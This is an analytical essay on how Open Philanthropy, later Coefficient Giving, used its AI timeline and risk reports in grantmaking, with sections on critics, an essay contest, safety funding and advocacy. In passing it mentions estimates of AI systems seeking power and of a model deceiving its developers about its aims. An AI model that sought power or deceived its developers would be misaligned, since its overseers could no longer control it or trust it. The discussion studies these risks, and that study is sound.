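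In a 2021 report, Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems would seek power and cause an existential catastrophe. He listed the conditions that would all have to hold, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about 5%. Tom Davidson's January 2023 report modelled how AI would speed up its own development. Cotra had left this effect out, and including it makes the forecast dates earlier.

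Open Philanthropy meant this research to inform its spending. Its *Our progress in 2019 and plans for 2020* called such investigations "key inputs into our cause prioritization". But the foundation had made AI a priority years before. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He said that without that belief, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but not such a high priority. In November 2021, after Cotra's report was finished, his estimate was still at least 10%.

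The reports therefore tested an assumption the foundation was already acting on, and broadly supported it. Nobody can know whether a very different answer would have led to cuts. The foundation had also not finished connecting the reports to particular grants. In its review of 2020, Open Philanthropy listed working out what the risks meant "for today's priorities" among its next tasks. In early 2021, in *AMA*, Cotra described trying to estimate how much risk the "last long-termist dollar" could remove. That estimate would have helped the foundation decide which grants to make now and which to leave for later. However, the foundation does not appear to have credited any particular grant to the three reports.

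### Whether the reports controlled the money

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believes the reports had a large and harmful influence. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), he argued that the foundation overestimated how long AI would take, underestimated the risk of disaster, and let these beliefs control its funding. He recalled staff telling him that MIRI's chances of a grant depended on views roughly like those in Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports. He also objected that Carlsmith's method multiplies many cautious guesses, which can make almost anything look improbable. Six steps at 80% each give 26%.

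Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022, replied that even a 10% chance by 2036 had been plenty to justify urgent action. He had spent much of his time asking what the foundation should do if only ten, five or three years remained. Another commenter thought that most of the safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with earlier dates and higher risks than the reports' headline figures, because staff believed they could do more good there. A former grantee remembered that an Open Philanthropy employee, when asked for an opinion, refused to give one because the employee didn't want grantees to tailor their beliefs to the funder's.

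These recollections come mostly from people who gave or received the money, but the 2016 statement, written at the time, supports them. If the foundation was already planning for AI within twenty years, a median of 2050 can't have controlled its grants in any simple way. Yudkowsky's complaint about MIRI may still be right, since a foundation can plan for early dates and still turn down a group whose views seem extreme. The foundation's beliefs are also hard to establish, because *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* says that Open Philanthropy has no single view on these debates.

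The clearest influence of Cotra's report was on someone outside the foundation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, replaced the numbers he disagreed with in her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. He says that working with the model changed his intuitions, which counts as conceptual use even though his median was twenty years earlier than hers. Yudkowsky objected that a model that can produce either date merely reflects what its user already thinks. That's a fair criticism of the model as a forecast, but it seems to have helped people find out which assumptions they disagree about.

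### An author's account of how the foundation used her work

Cotra joined the foundation in 2016 and worked there for more than six years before making a grant herself. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, she said she thought most decisions on technical safety grants between 2015 and 2022 rested on rules of thumb, such as whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. She found this reasonable but unsatisfying, because she wanted to be able to explain which problem each line of research addressed and what success would achieve.

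The demand for deep reports came largely from Karnofsky, and much of it disappeared when he left. He argued with the researcher about the substance and wanted to know the results, but her research "was not integrated into a whole." She thinks that under different leaders the foundation would probably have paid an outside institute to do this sort of work.

Cotra's first grants had little to do with her research. In late 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with a foundation that had promised money to hundreds of people. Open Philanthropy invited those affected to apply, and Cotra made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks. She took over the technical safety programme in late 2023 and wrote a long memo arguing that Open Philanthropy should form its own views on which research mattered. She had hoped her managers would argue with her, but they were doubtful and told her she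 could try.

Cotra then designed an unusually narrow call for proposals to build realistic, difficult tests of AI agents, and the foundation awarded about $25 million through it. Of all the grants she describes, these drew the most on years of research on AI risk, and they came about because a researcher had taken charge of a budget. The approach was slow, and Cotra concedes that she might have funded twice as much work across ten areas if she had put less effort into each grant.

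After a sabbatical, Cotra spent most of 2025 advising Emily Oehlsen, who had taken over the foundation's work on catastrophic risks. Oehlsen wanted to know what past grants had achieved and how expectations about AI should shape strategy. Cotra said it was the first time she knew that her manager needed her answers and would act on them.

Cotra's account is one person's memory of a job that had made her unhappy, and she may underrate effects she did not see. But researchers who describe how others use their work usually have reason to exaggerate its influence, and she played hers down. Her former employer, Coefficient Giving, partly agrees. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI for safety work and an actual funding plan. Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson all left in 2025, and the foundation is considering a new research team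 to inform its grants.

### Prizes for changing the funder's mind

*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 for essays with new considerations that could influence the foundation's views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. An essay could win by changing a judge's estimate, clarifying a concept, or identifying what a disagreement depended on.

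Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists the six winners, chosen from 135 entries. All six gave reasons to expect AI later or to worry about it less. One of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Another winner estimated a chance of under 1% that a model would, by default, deceive its developers about its aims.

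Schukraft told readers not to interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton" after some took the results as a sign that the foundation was becoming less worried. He explained that the judges had wanted the best challenges to their own position, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical than the judges. According to the official announcement, the judges had also sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. The announcement doesn't identify any belief or grant that an entry changed.

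Yudkowsky considers the outcome predictable, and thinks an institution that wants to look open-minded will reward only the kind of criticism it finds comfortable. An essay arguing that the foundation was far too relaxed about AI risk would also have challenged it, and no such essay won. But judges who already took the risk seriously may have favoured the sceptical essays because the arguments were newer to them.

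The foundation gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament in which specialists and skilled general forecasters debated existential risks. Schukraft called its results the best recent challenge to the foundation's view of AI, but they have held up poorly. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, the skilled forecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra had predicted runs of $1 billion by 2025. The foundation would have made worse decisions if it had deferred to the forecasters. Low uptake isn't always a failure, because a funder that commissions criticism is sometimes right to consider it and not change course.

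### Why safety grants tripled in 2025

Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. It attributes the increase to its staff's conclusion in early 2025 that more capable models had made safety experiments easier to do, so the field now lacked money and people more than promising ideas. The staff published a detailed call for proposals, simplified the approval process and made over 200 grants.

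The decision rested on staff's observation of the field, and the letter's author, chief executive Alexander Berger, doesn't connect it to any of the three reports. He also writes that he had been sceptical about AI risk and kept expecting progress to slow. He changed his mind because progress didn't slow, as shown by METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and a similar index from the research group Epoch AI. This is conceptual use of research by the head of the organisation. Anyone could follow these measurements from year to year, whereas a forecast for 2050 can't be checked that way until much later.

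### Funders that can't adopt the results themselves

Coefficient Giving controls its grants but not what labs do with the research it pays for. The same is true of funds set up by governments and companies. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from its four founding companies and several philanthropists. The money was mainly for outside researchers to develop better ways of testing models. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. The project's backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business.

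A grant agreement binds the researcher who signs it, but a lab that contributed money can ignore the findings unless it has separately promised to consider them. Labs can probably use research on testing more easily, because it fits an existing routine, whereas a new training method may require them to rebuild something that works. Labs that help fund the research might also be more likely to use it if their engineers follow the projects, though funding it also gives them some say over which questions get money.

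### Whether to pay for research or advocacy

Some advocates argue that researchers have already produced enough good proposals on AI, and that funders should instead pay for people to persuade politicians to adopt them. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* said in 2020 that the funder aimed to support both research and "practice and influence", so the disagreement is mainly about how much to spend on each.

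In 2025 an American advocate used job titles on organisations' websites and LinkedIn to estimate how many researchers and advocates work on AI governance in the United States. The count was 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 to one. It left out the advocate's own group of ten, which was running out of money after most of the large safety funders had turned it down. Including those ten lowers the ratio to about 3.1. The list of names is private and job titles are a rough way to classify people, but researchers probably do outnumber advocates by a wide margin.

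It is harder to show from that ratio that the next dollar should go to advocacy. The advocate compared research to surveying a building site, which is useless without enough carpenters. But one study can serve any number of advocates, and the right proportion depends on how finished the proposals are. US tax law also limits how much lobbying a charity can do, so some of the imbalance reflects what donors may legally fund.

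In a 2026 post, the head of another think tank made a similar case, estimating that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers had never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. This is a guess from someone who acknowledged a stake in the answer. The post also reported that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI contained the word "takeover", though others may have raised the same worry in different words. It added that in 2023 companies had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission as civil society groups did. This shows unequal access, but the EU still adopted binding rules for the most capable models.

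Housing offers better evidence for the advocates. In the early 2010s many economists agreed that zoning rules made homes more expensive, yet hardly anyone was campaigning to change them. Coefficient Giving became the first large funder of groups that campaigned for changes, and it credits them with leading the way to major reforms in New York and California. The experiment with Brazilian mayors also supports the advocates. But economists had largely settled the zoning question, and the mayors only had to send a letter. Few AI proposals are as well settled or as easy to carry out.

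The American advocate's writing lists eleven "orphaned" policies that nobody was promoting, most of which lack basic details. Researchers had suggested that AI companies promise to share extraordinary profits, but nobody had drafted the clause. The advocate's group favoured compulsory insurance for developers but never worked out how much cover to require. Plans to monitor advanced chips had no solid cost estimates. Even a politician who supported one of these policies would have had no finished proposal to vote on.

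The case against abstract research is stronger than the case against research in general. When the advocate's group drafted a model bill, congressional staff kept asking which department would run the proposed new office. The group learned from NIST employees that the agency did not want to enforce safety rules, and concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulator. This is also research, though of a kind academic papers rarely contain, and the group discovered it was needed only by drafting a bill and talking to officials.

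A more radical argument is that technical safety research can backfire without regulation, because careful labs adopt the findings and slow down while careless ones overtake them. This depends on how much the safeguards cost. The monitoring that OpenAI made compulsory after the Hugging Face attack is expensive enough to handicap a lab in a close race, but many of the flaws that government testers reported took far less effort to fix. Where a safeguard is expensive, a funder has good reason to support both the research that shows it is needed and work on a law requiring it at every lab.
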